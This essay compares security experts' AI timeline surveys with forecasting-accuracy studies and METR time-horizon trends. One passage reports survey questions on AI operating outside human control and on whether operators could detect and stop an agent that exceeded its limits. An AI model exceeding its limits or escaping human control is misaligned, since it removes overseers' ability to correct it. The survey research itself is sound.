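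AI specialists have answered a similar question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. But the Panel defined a catastrophe as killing more than a tenth of the world's people, roughly 800 million. That death threshold is about eighty times IST's, so IST's higher numbers do not show that security practitioners are more worried than AI experts.

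### Two broader surveys

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks geostrategists and foresight specialists every year what the world will look like in a decade. Its latest survey ran from November 14 to December 5, 2025. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 447 people in 72 countries, about half of them Americans. Fifty-eight percent of respondents expected AGI by 2036, which the survey defined as AI "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". The figure includes both people who thought AGI slightly more likely than not and people who were sure of it.

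Seventy percent of these respondents also thought China would try to take Taiwan by force by 2036, more than 40 percent expected another world war, and 85 percent thought at least one more country or territory would get nuclear weapons. People who expect so much upheaval may also say yes to AGI without having thought hard about AI, though they could be right about all of it. Some of the Atlantic Council's own staff disagreed with the results. Two of its economists called the majority "very likely wrong" to expect China's economy to overtake America's, and a senior director in its technology programmes said it was not certain that current methods would lead to AGI. The Council's *Global Foresight 2036* says that the exercise is meant to provoke thought and that the future is impossible to predict.

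The third survey comes from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organisation and think tank. Between April 30 and June 16, 2026, it received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report respondents' expectations for the world in 2035 on two scales from 0 to 100. One covered how many countries or companies would be able to build frontier AI, from two or three to dozens, and the other covered whether countries would follow common rules. The published results give no date for AGI.

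More than 80 percent of respondents expected little coherence in the rules, but respondents were divided over who would be able to build frontier AI. Forty-six percent expected a few actors and 54 percent expected many, with only a tenth of the answers near the middle. Brandt and Segal suggest that one group expects models to keep improving as they get bigger, which would keep frontier AI expensive, while the other expects breakthroughs that make it cheap. Sixty-one percent of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected the technology to stay concentrated, compared with 32 percent of those aged 65 and over.

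The disagreement matters for defence planning because a government facing two or three rivals with frontier AI needs different defences from one facing dozens. But it is weak evidence about whether these experts underrate AI. A person could expect the technology to spread widely because they think progress will be fast, or because they think the leaders will stop making progress and everyone else will catch up.

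### Comparing the dates with AI experts' forecasts

The Panel asked about AGI in its eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and overlapped with the start of IST's survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The three AGI questions were worded as follows.

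| Survey | Respondents | What counted as AGI | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, April–July 2026 | 111 US-based practitioners | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median date 2032 |
| Aylward and colleagues, November–December 2025 | 447 strategists and foresight specialists | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across any task | 58 percent expect it by 2036 |
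| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI experts and superforecasters | AI on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour; most panellists must agree that it exists | Median date 2050 (experts), if it happens before 2100 |

The true gap is wider than 18 years, because the experts' date in the last row applies only if the Panel recognises AGI before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. Their median date was 2050, and half of 80 percent is about a 40 percent chance by then. Their upper quartile was 2065, which gives about 60 percent, so they would reach even odds between 2050 and 2065. The same calculation gives about 20 percent by 2039. These estimates are rough, since the medians may belong to different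 people. By comparison, IST's median respondent was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040.

Some of this gap must come from the wording. "Human-level" leaves open which human is meant, whereas the Panel specifies someone who outperforms most of her profession. People also rarely take phrases like "all domains" and "any task" literally in survey questions, so a respondent impressed by a chatbot that can discuss law, chemistry and poetry may feel that it nearly qualifies already. The Panel's wording requires respondents to consider every office job, including those AI does badly.

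The Panel also sets conditions unrelated to ability. A company could have a model with the required ability in its laboratory for a year or more before the model was on sale, was cheap enough and had convinced most of the panellists. This last condition turns the question into a forecast of other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented such forecasts as ordinary probabilities, and the Institute corrected it after critics pointed out the error.

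IST's respondents expected superhuman AI in 2038, which gives a rough limit on how much of the gap comes from the difference in required ability. The Panel's AGI is probably more capable than IST's AGI but less capable than that superhuman AI. If so, IST's respondents would have dated the Panel's AGI to 2038 at the latest, and the difference in required ability would explain at most six years of the gap. The Panel's extra conditions or real disagreement would have to explain the other dozen years or more.

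But this assumes that people answer consistently when the wording changes, and they often don't. The AI researchers in the survey that Kannegieter cited expected all labour to be automated decades later than work like their own. If wording can shift one group's forecasts by decades, it could account for the whole difference between the Panel and IST. It is much less likely to be hiding a difference in the opposite direction. So the criticism that security experts expect AGI later than people who study AI looks wrong for the people IST surveyed.

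It is unclear whether their earlier date is a better forecast. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, citing a model by the AI Futures Project and a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about "weakly general" AI, which sounds like a lower bar. They do not cite the Panel in that comparison, although two of the four authors work for the institute that runs it. The Panel can also be wrong. By May 2026, a new model had nearly reached the level its experts expected of AI at the end of the year.

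### Who answered, and who didn't

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest other people. Of those who completed the survey, 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent dealt with AI's risks or opportunities in their jobs. More than half named technology or technology policy as a main area of expertise, while 16 percent named intelligence. Only about twenty had served in an intelligence agency. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue.

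The effect could be large. Suppose only half of American security practitioners would name 2035 or earlier, but that half was four times as likely as the rest to receive an invitation and spend up to 50 minutes on a survey about AI. Then 80 percent of respondents would name 2035 or earlier, which matches the survey's result. Nobody knows the real ratio, but four to one is believable when nearly everyone in the sample has already worked on AI policy.

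The Future of Life Institute funded the survey. It campaigns on the dangers of AI and hosts a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. IST says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and it is hard to see how a funder could change the years that respondents forecast. The funder could more easily have influenced which questions the survey asked and which answers the publicity stressed. Several questions concerned loss of control, catastrophe and "red lines" for AI. The foreword states that "every finding here assumes" that AI could become extraordinarily powerful.

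The Atlantic Council also drew respondents from its own network, but its survey covered world affairs in general, so an interest in AI was less of a reason to take part. It defined AGI about as broadly as IST did. Fewer of its respondents expected AGI: 58 percent expected it by 2036, compared with 80 percent of IST's by 2035. We would expect such a gap if IST's sample leaned towards people who were enthusiastic or worried about AI. But the gap could also reflect the Atlantic Council's more international sample or its earlier survey date. Its respondents answered about half a year before IST's, and before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable that the company held back its release. Several people told IST that their own forecasts had moved earlier in recent months.

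Experts' forecasts about AI may depend less on their field than one might think. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) found no systematic differences among the forecasts of the Panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. But the policy professionals had agreed to answer questions about AI every month, so they too were hardly typical of their field.

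Of the three samples, CFR's probably comes closest to ordinary foreign policy experts. CFR recruited respondents by email from its own members and from a network of foreign policy institutes abroad. Seventy-three percent of respondents rated themselves familiar or deeply familiar with international relations, but only 39 percent said the same about technical developments in AI. But 17 percent worked mainly in AI or computer science research, and most used chatbots at work every day. CFR didn't ask IST's question about AGI, though answers from the members who knew little about AI would have been the most useful comparison for this debate.

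Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier public data on the security community's views of AI, and a co-author from the Forecasting Research Institute said at the launch that her organisation had always found this community hard to reach. None of the three surveys singles out regional or military analysts who do not work on AI, so the results do not show when, if ever, a China specialist at the DIA or an artillery officer on a planning staff expects AGI.

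### What respondents say about their colleagues

In written comments, IST's respondents agreed almost universally that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Another said that people in the field were only now starting conversations that specialists had been having for years.

This is the best evidence in any of the surveys that ordinary analysts are behind, but it is second-hand. The question also invited criticism by asking for the most significant gap in the community's understanding of AI. People who work on AI would probably say that their colleagues give it too little attention even if those colleagues gave it quite a lot. But one respondent thought that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to fit into military equipment. A few rejected AGI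 as a basis for policy.

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) reports similar complaints from OpenAI's interviews with senior national security figures. One said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." On this account, officials have seen the evidence but do not feel its force, so the failure is at the stage of judging. No one interviewed was confident they could predict AI's future. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described decision makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers.

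OpenAI sells AI to governments, so it has an interest in finding that they underestimate the technology. The circle of experts is also small. Shanahan co-wrote the foreword to IST's survey, Mitre gave the keynote at its launch, and Danzig was another of OpenAI's interviewees. When several publications report the same worry about the Pentagon, some of those reports may rely on the same people.

### Slow to respond

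When IST asked respondents to choose the main gaps in defending against AI threats from a list, most of the answers concerned institutions. Fifty-nine percent picked the speed of response, 48 percent legal and regulatory frameworks, and 38 percent coordination between government and industry. Everyone saw the options in the same order, which may have raised the share for whichever came first, but the written comments are consistent with the ranking. "I believe we are slow to act, react, and plan," one respondent wrote. Others complained that officials lack the technical knowledge to check what AI companies tell them.

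CFR's respondents were no kinder. Only 5 percent thought that domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, were keeping pace with AI.

Respondents disagreed about what the government should do faster. Some wanted quicker adoption, and in roughly a quarter of the comments on what holds back military AI, respondents blamed slow procurement. One said that leaders had focused too much on risk. Others wanted faster safeguards or more spending on arms control. The Pentagon has officially chosen speed of adoption. Its AI strategy of January 2026 says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official who wants stricter testing and one who wants faster purchasing can both tick "speed of response", but faster purchasing could make the official who wants stricter testing more anxious.

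IST's most worrying claim is that the government has no mechanism for acting on a warning sign that people are losing control of an AI system. The survey's summary says respondents "were clear" about this, but the detailed findings attribute the concern about loss of control to a "smaller but insistent group" of people who wrote comments, and say that remarks about the missing mechanism were about as common. These comments are some evidence, since many of these people have worked in the offices that would have to respond, but they are much weaker evidence than answers to a direct question from all 111 respondents would have been.

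The survey asked its cybersecurity specialists, about 42 people, whether operators could detect an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Forty-eight percent said it depended entirely on how the system was built, and 26 percent said it would be difficult or impossible. If the first group is right, operators who decide promptly to step in might still fail unless the system was designed to let them.

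In their foreword, Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, conclude that the community is largely right about AI but that its institutions have failed to act. Danzig makes a similar complaint when he says the Pentagon is awake but will not get out of bed. The conclusion also fits the answers of respondents who expect AGI by 2032 and call their own government slow. But the sample mixes serving officials with people who have left government or never joined it, and people outside government don't control its budgets or plans. The officials who control them may not share the respondents' view of AI. In that case, the inaction would reflect a different judgment about AI, and a faster bureaucracy would not change it.

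## How accurate are security experts' forecasts in general?

The typical respondent to IST's survey expects AGI by 2032. To decide how much weight to give that date, we can look at how well people in the same professions have forecast other things. Researchers have scored tens of thousands of their judgments, and the results conflict. Officials who took a test at military colleges were badly overconfident, while Canadian intelligence analysts writing real reports were accurate and a little too cautious.

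### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is hard to grade. If an analyst gives a coup a 70 percent chance and no coup happens, she may have judged badly or been unlucky. Luck tends to even out over many forecasts. She is well calibrated if events she gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities.

The usual measure of overall accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. Probabilities range from 0 to 1, and an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, while someone who answers 50 percent every time scores 0.25, whatever happens.

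Suppose two analysts forecast the same five events. The bold one gives each event a 90 percent chance of happening, and the cautious one gives each a 60 percent chance. Three of the five happen.

| Event | Outcome | Bold analyst's squared error | Cautious analyst's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ceasefire lasts until June | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| The president wins re-election | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
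| The army tests a new missile | 0 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Parliament ratifies the treaty | 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| The finance minister resigns | 0 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | **0.33** | **0.24** |

The analysts leaned the same way on every event, so they were right and wrong on the same ones. But the bold analyst scored worse, and would have done better by answering 50 percent to everything. Her score was 0.15 better than her colleague's on each event they got right and 0.45 worse on each one they got wrong, so she needed to be right more than three-quarters of the time to come out ahead. If all five events had happened, she would have done much better than her colleague, scoring 0.01 against 0.16.

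The cautious analyst's calibration was perfect, but her forecasts were of little use, because she gave the same number to the events that happened and the events that didn't. Telling these apart is a separate skill, called discrimination. Statisticians can split the Brier score to show both:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The second term is zero for both analysts because neither discriminated at all. The bold analyst's score differs from her colleague's by 0.09, the square of the gap between her forecast of 0.9 and the true rate of 0.6.

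### A test for 1,894 officials

The largest public collection of security officials' probability judgments comes from *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners between 2015 and 2023. They were studying at the US National War College, the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College or the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. Almost three-quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes, more than 90 percent of students took part, so the results depend much less on who chose to answer than those of the recent surveys about AI.

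Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Another question was whether there were more refugees from Syria or from Venezuela. Friedman told them not to look anything up. In all, he collected 63,130 judgments on more than 250 questions.

When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. The statements they rated as more likely were more often true, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. Ninety-six percent would have improved their scores by moving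 every answer closer to 50 percent.

Using words instead of numbers made little difference. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32 percent of the time. The officials were about as overconfident as 775 people researchers recruited online to take the same survey as one War College class.

The errors also leaned in one direction. Statements that officials rated at 90 percent were true 33 percentage points less often than they expected, while statements they rated at 10 percent were true only 22 points more often. Friedman suspected a tendency towards false positives, but the wording of the questions could have produced the same pattern, so he ran an experiment. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average estimates should add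 up to at most 100 percent. Across 280 such pairs of questions, they added up to 110 percent on average, and 244 pairs exceeded 100 percent.

Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, and that they tend to agree with statements they are asked about. His example is the aluminium tubes that Iraq imported before the 2003 war. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for ordinary rockets. Friedman thinks that comparing the two explanations from the start might have helped.

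Some of the bias was easy to remove. Friedman showed a randomly chosen group of officials a page about the overconfidence of earlier classes, which took them an average of two minutes to read. Their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not seen the page, and nearly all the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. But even the trained group did worse on average than if they had answered 50 percent to every question. Each official took the survey only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

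Only 2,546 of the judgments, about 4 percent, concerned the future, so Friedman's evidence is mostly about what officials think they know of the present. The questions about the future included whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, and whether Liz Truss would become Britain's prime minister. Officials were even more overconfident and more prone to false positives on these questions, though the questions may also have been harder. Friedman describes his topics as military, economic and political, and none of his examples is about technology.

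### Canadian analysts who were too cautious

*Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier study of political experts' forecasts, published in 2005, had reached a similarly gloomy result. The experts were overconfident. They did better than undergraduates, but even the best did much worse than good statistical models. They were also no more accurate in their own specialties than experts from other fields, whom Tetlock called "dilettantes". These dilettantes also had doctorates, so the finding doesn't support some readers' conclusion that amateurs forecast as well as experts.

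In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts had made as part of their jobs between 2005 and 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa for Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior officials. In internal versions of their reports, they gave each forecast a numerical probability, such as a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war in the next six months. To score the forecasts, Mandel and Barnes had outside experts establish what had happened.

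The Brier score was 0.074. By coincidence, the uncertainty in these events was the same as in the five-event example, so the score splits up as follows:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Unlike the two analysts in the example, the Canadian analysts could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't. This ability removed about three-quarters of the uncertainty about outcomes, compared with about a fifth for Tetlock's best forecasters. In 94 percent of their forecasts, the Canadian analysts gave a probability above 50 percent to an event that happened or below 50 percent to one that didn't.

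The Canadian analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes found that the forecasts would have been better calibrated if readers had treated 60 percent as 75 and 75 percent as 90. Analysts were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60 percent than to 90, but that correction would have made the Canadian forecasts worse.

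The published score leaves out two groups of forecasts. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers were worded too loosely for anyone to say clearly whether the event had happened, and others had no number because analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". When Mandel and Barnes added each group back in with middling values, the score worsened to 0.090 and 0.097 respectively. Leaving out these forecasts had made the Canadians look slightly more accurate, but the effect was far too small to explain the difference from Friedman's officials.

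### Snap judgments and finished reports

Friedman measured people's first reactions, whereas each Canadian forecast was drafted by an analyst, reviewed by a manager, and often commented on by colleagues or other officials. The Canadian analysts were specialists who could choose which forecasts to make and look up whatever they needed. A colonel at the War College had to give opinions on African insurgents, Saudi oil exports and Chinese investment from memory in a single sitting.

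The analysts also had to defend their numbers to people who could affect their careers. Mandel and Barnes think this pressure made the analysts careful, which would explain why they were most cautious on important questions. Friedman suggests that an organisation may reduce its members' overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. The difficulty of the questions may also matter, because people are usually more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. A quiz full of close calls therefore makes most people look overconfident.

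If this is right, overconfidence should be a bigger problem among people who read intelligence than among those who write it. A minister reacting to a headline about AI between meetings is in much the same position as Friedman's officials, while a joint estimate that several agencies have argued over for months is more like a Canadian report.

But review does not guarantee accuracy. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) examined 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports, each reflecting the consensus of experts from several agencies. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. Events that the analysts read as having around a 70 percent chance happened a third of the time, and those read as having about a 30 percent chance happened one time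 in 29. On this evidence, American reports shared the tendency towards false positives that Friedman later found in individuals.

Mandel (2019) argued in *Too soon to tell* that this method could not show what the analysts who wrote the reports had believed. The five readers had written down their own forecasts before opening each report, and their interpretations closely matched their own opinions. Readers whose own forecasts were inaccurate also inferred inaccurate forecasts from the reports. This objection is strong enough that the American result should count for much less than the Canadian one, where the analysts supplied the numbers themselves.

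Better evidence is scarce because few agencies check their forecasts. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts and so do not know how good they are. *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable* (Friedman and Zeckhauser) makes the same criticism of the American agencies. The Canadian division was unusual in writing down numbers at all, and it may have been unusual in other ways.

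### Did superforecasters beat the CIA?

According to a popular story, amateur superforecasters were 30 percent more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified material. If that were true, there would be a good case for having the amateurs make AI forecasts instead of the agencies.

IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, funded forecasting tournaments between 2010 and 2015. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes how teams of researchers polled volunteers about world events and competed to combine the answers into the most accurate forecasts. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It trained its volunteers, put them in teams and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Each year it labeled the top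 2 percent of its forecasters "superforecasters."

Meanwhile, intelligence analysts were using a prediction market on a classified network. They used points rather than money to trade shares that would pay out if, say, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon by a certain date. If a share traded at 60 percent of its payout, the traders collectively thought the event had about a 60 percent chance. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, but agencies rarely cited the results in their reports.

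In November 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the best outside forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for analysts who could read intercepted messages. The claim spread, and in *Superforecasting*, Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016) told business readers that the forecasting contests "pitted thousands of amateurs against seasoned intelligence analysts".

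People usually support the claim with an unpublished comparison by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA manager, and his colleagues. On 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7 percent more accurate than the analysts' market. The research consultancy Arb concluded in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022) that the comparison did not show what people thought it did.

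Goldstein's comparison is limited because it had no group made up only of superforecasters. The winning method combined a few dozen of them with many ordinary volunteers. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the Project, confirm this and say there is no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. They also point out that fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, and they do not know which figures he had seen.

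Some indirect evidence favors the superforecasters. The following year, the Project ran a market for superforecasters alone, and it was about as accurate as the method that had beaten the analysts. This suggests that the superforecasters' market would have been more accurate than the analysts' market, but nobody compared the two directly.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The Project's winning formula gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent. The analysts' forecasts were combined only through a thinly traded market. The Project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when they used a market too, and the plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Arb's reviewers concluded that the formula probably accounted for part of the gap. The analysts might have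 closed much of it with the same formula.

The analysts may not have been forecasting within their expertise. They chose their own questions, and one commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun.

It is still impressive that outsiders without classified information, whose forecasts were combined by a good formula, predicted world events more accurately than a prediction market of analysts who had it. But this mainly supports using better methods to combine forecasts, which would presumably help the analysts too. Arb's reviewers also suggested, without much confidence, that expertise might matter more in a technical field such as machine learning than in geopolitics.

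### Does any of this carry over to AI?

Friedman's officials believed too many of the statements he put to them. If they treated AI the same way, they would be too ready to accept that AI will do all office work by 2035, or that AI progress will stall before then if someone asked them about that instead. This is different from the charge against security experts, which is that they expect too little from AI.

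IST asked its respondents for the chance that AI would operate outside human control, but did not ask a comparable group for the chance that it would stay under control. If its respondents shared the bias that Friedman measured, their answers would be about five percentage points too high on average. That is too small to change how to read their median answer of 33 percent.

Friedman's finding on overconfidence applies to both believers and sceptics. IST's median respondent was 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040, while Lindsay put the chance of AGI in 2041 at approximately zero. Their definitions differ, but people who are this sure of a political question are often wrong, and both would be wise to move some way towards the middle. Friedman suggests treating 10 percent as closer to 40, but many of the unlikely-sounding statements in his survey were true. Applied more widely, the same correction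 would give many absurd claims a 40 percent chance.

A skill that improves political forecasts might make forecasts about AI worse. Political forecasters face many questions about dramatic events that never happen. About 18 of the 99 events that Stastny and Lehner took from American reports happened. An analyst who gets regular feedback on such questions will learn to predict little change, and her scores will improve. But AI models have been getting better every few months, so it has usually been wrong to assume that next year's models will be much like this year's. Expecting little change could be one of the professional habits that critics complain about, though none of these studies tested for it.

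The forecasts in these studies also cover short periods. Friedman's examples mostly look ahead six months or less, and the Canadian forecasts reached about a year ahead. A forecast of AGI in 2032 looks much further ahead, and there is little to compare it with. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment on ten-year forecasts takes ten years to produce results.

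The Canadian findings suggest one way official assessments of AI could be too mild. If review makes analysts most timid about hard and important subjects, an analyst with good reason to be 90 percent sure that a dangerous capability is coming may end up writing 75 percent. But that assumes she is as good at judging AI as the Canadians were at judging the Middle East. They had usually done postgraduate study, and many had spent years working or travelling in the region. Few analysts have had a comparable chance to learn about frontier AI, and caution may be justified for those who haven't.

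## How well has anyone forecast AI progress?

Most forecasts of AI progress since 2022 have been too low. AI researchers, superforecasters, the general public and several people who follow AI trends professionally all underestimated it, though a few forecasters overestimated it in 2025. It would therefore be unfair to judge any security experts who expected too little progress without comparing them with other forecasters.

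### From a set of tasks to a doubling time

Much of the recent record concerns METR's time horizon, which METR usually publishes for success rates of 50 and 80 percent. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this as a regression on the logarithm of the time people take to complete a task. METR therefore assumes that each doubling of a task's length cuts a model's odds of success by the same factor.

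In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Making the tasks about 5.5 times shorter therefore raised GPT-5's odds of success from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1. The curve is symmetrical on this scale, so making the tasks 5.5 times longer should divide the odds by four, for a 20 percent chance of success at about twelve and a half hours. The curve would give that answer even if METR had no tasks of that length.

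A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50 percent horizon. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling of the horizon takes up the same space. The points fall close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. For example, if the horizon grows from one hour to eight in 21 months, it has doubled three times, or once every seven months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports an actual doubling time of seven months for the six years up to March 2025.

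The line has since become steeper. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. By November 2026, press accounts of METR's chart, such as Newsroom America's, put it at four months.

METR treats the time people need for each task as exactly known. An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could put them off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So METR's data are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how good it is.

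Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so models progressed through that range easily. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. This may have made earlier progress look faster than it was. It does little to explain the faster pace since mid-2025, because the best models were already past the easy range by then.

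### How much the doubling time matters

The arithmetic of an extrapolation is short:

months until a threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. A working month, about 167 hours, is 54 times as long, or about 5.75 doublings. The table shows when the horizon would reach this and other thresholds if it doubled every four, five or seven months from April 2026.

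| Task length, at 80 percent success | Doublings needed | Every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working day (8 hours) | 1.4 | September 2026 | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.7 | June 2027 | October 2027 | June 2028 |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.75 | March 2028 | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | May 2029 | February 2030 | September 2031 |

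Each month added to the doubling time delays the date of a working-month horizon by nearly six months and that of a working-year horizon by more than nine. An error in the starting point matters less. If METR had overestimated Mythos Preview's horizon by a factor of 2.3, every date in the four-month column would be about five months later.

The statistical uncertainty in the doubling time is small, but it is harder to know which trend will hold. METR found that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. The data can't show where progress might level off, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential in its early part, and small changes in the measurements would greatly change its estimated ceiling. Someone who expects a plateau may be right, but needs a reason other than these data.

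### Forecasts that were too slow

In the summer and autumn of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters and domain experts estimated the chances of various dangers and of nearer-term events that would test their judgment. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6 percent. An AI reached it in July 2025. In a retrospective that year, the Institute averaged the probabilities each group had given to this result and to the scores AI had reached on three benchmarks. The average was 9.7 percent for superforecasters and 24.6 percent for domain experts.

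AI researchers also did badly at forecasting progress in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians could take several years to validate the result. Benjamin Todd, who also makes AI forecasts, had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

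Todd is a member of the Institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and most of the panel's near-term forecasts he reviewed were also too low. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most panellists expected less. AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

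Todd chose which forecasts to review, and many of them concerned benchmarks, which developers try hard to beat. But he included his own failures and explained them. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages, treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as closer to a rise from 10 to 12 percent. At a steady pace of improvement, it is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

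In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast what METR's 80 percent horizon would be at the end of the year. The best published figure when the survey opened on April 20 was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

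The experts' forecast followed the long-run trend almost exactly, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December. A doubling time of four months would have given 6.4 hours. The panel had also started from a figure that was out of date because METR had not yet published its result for a better model.

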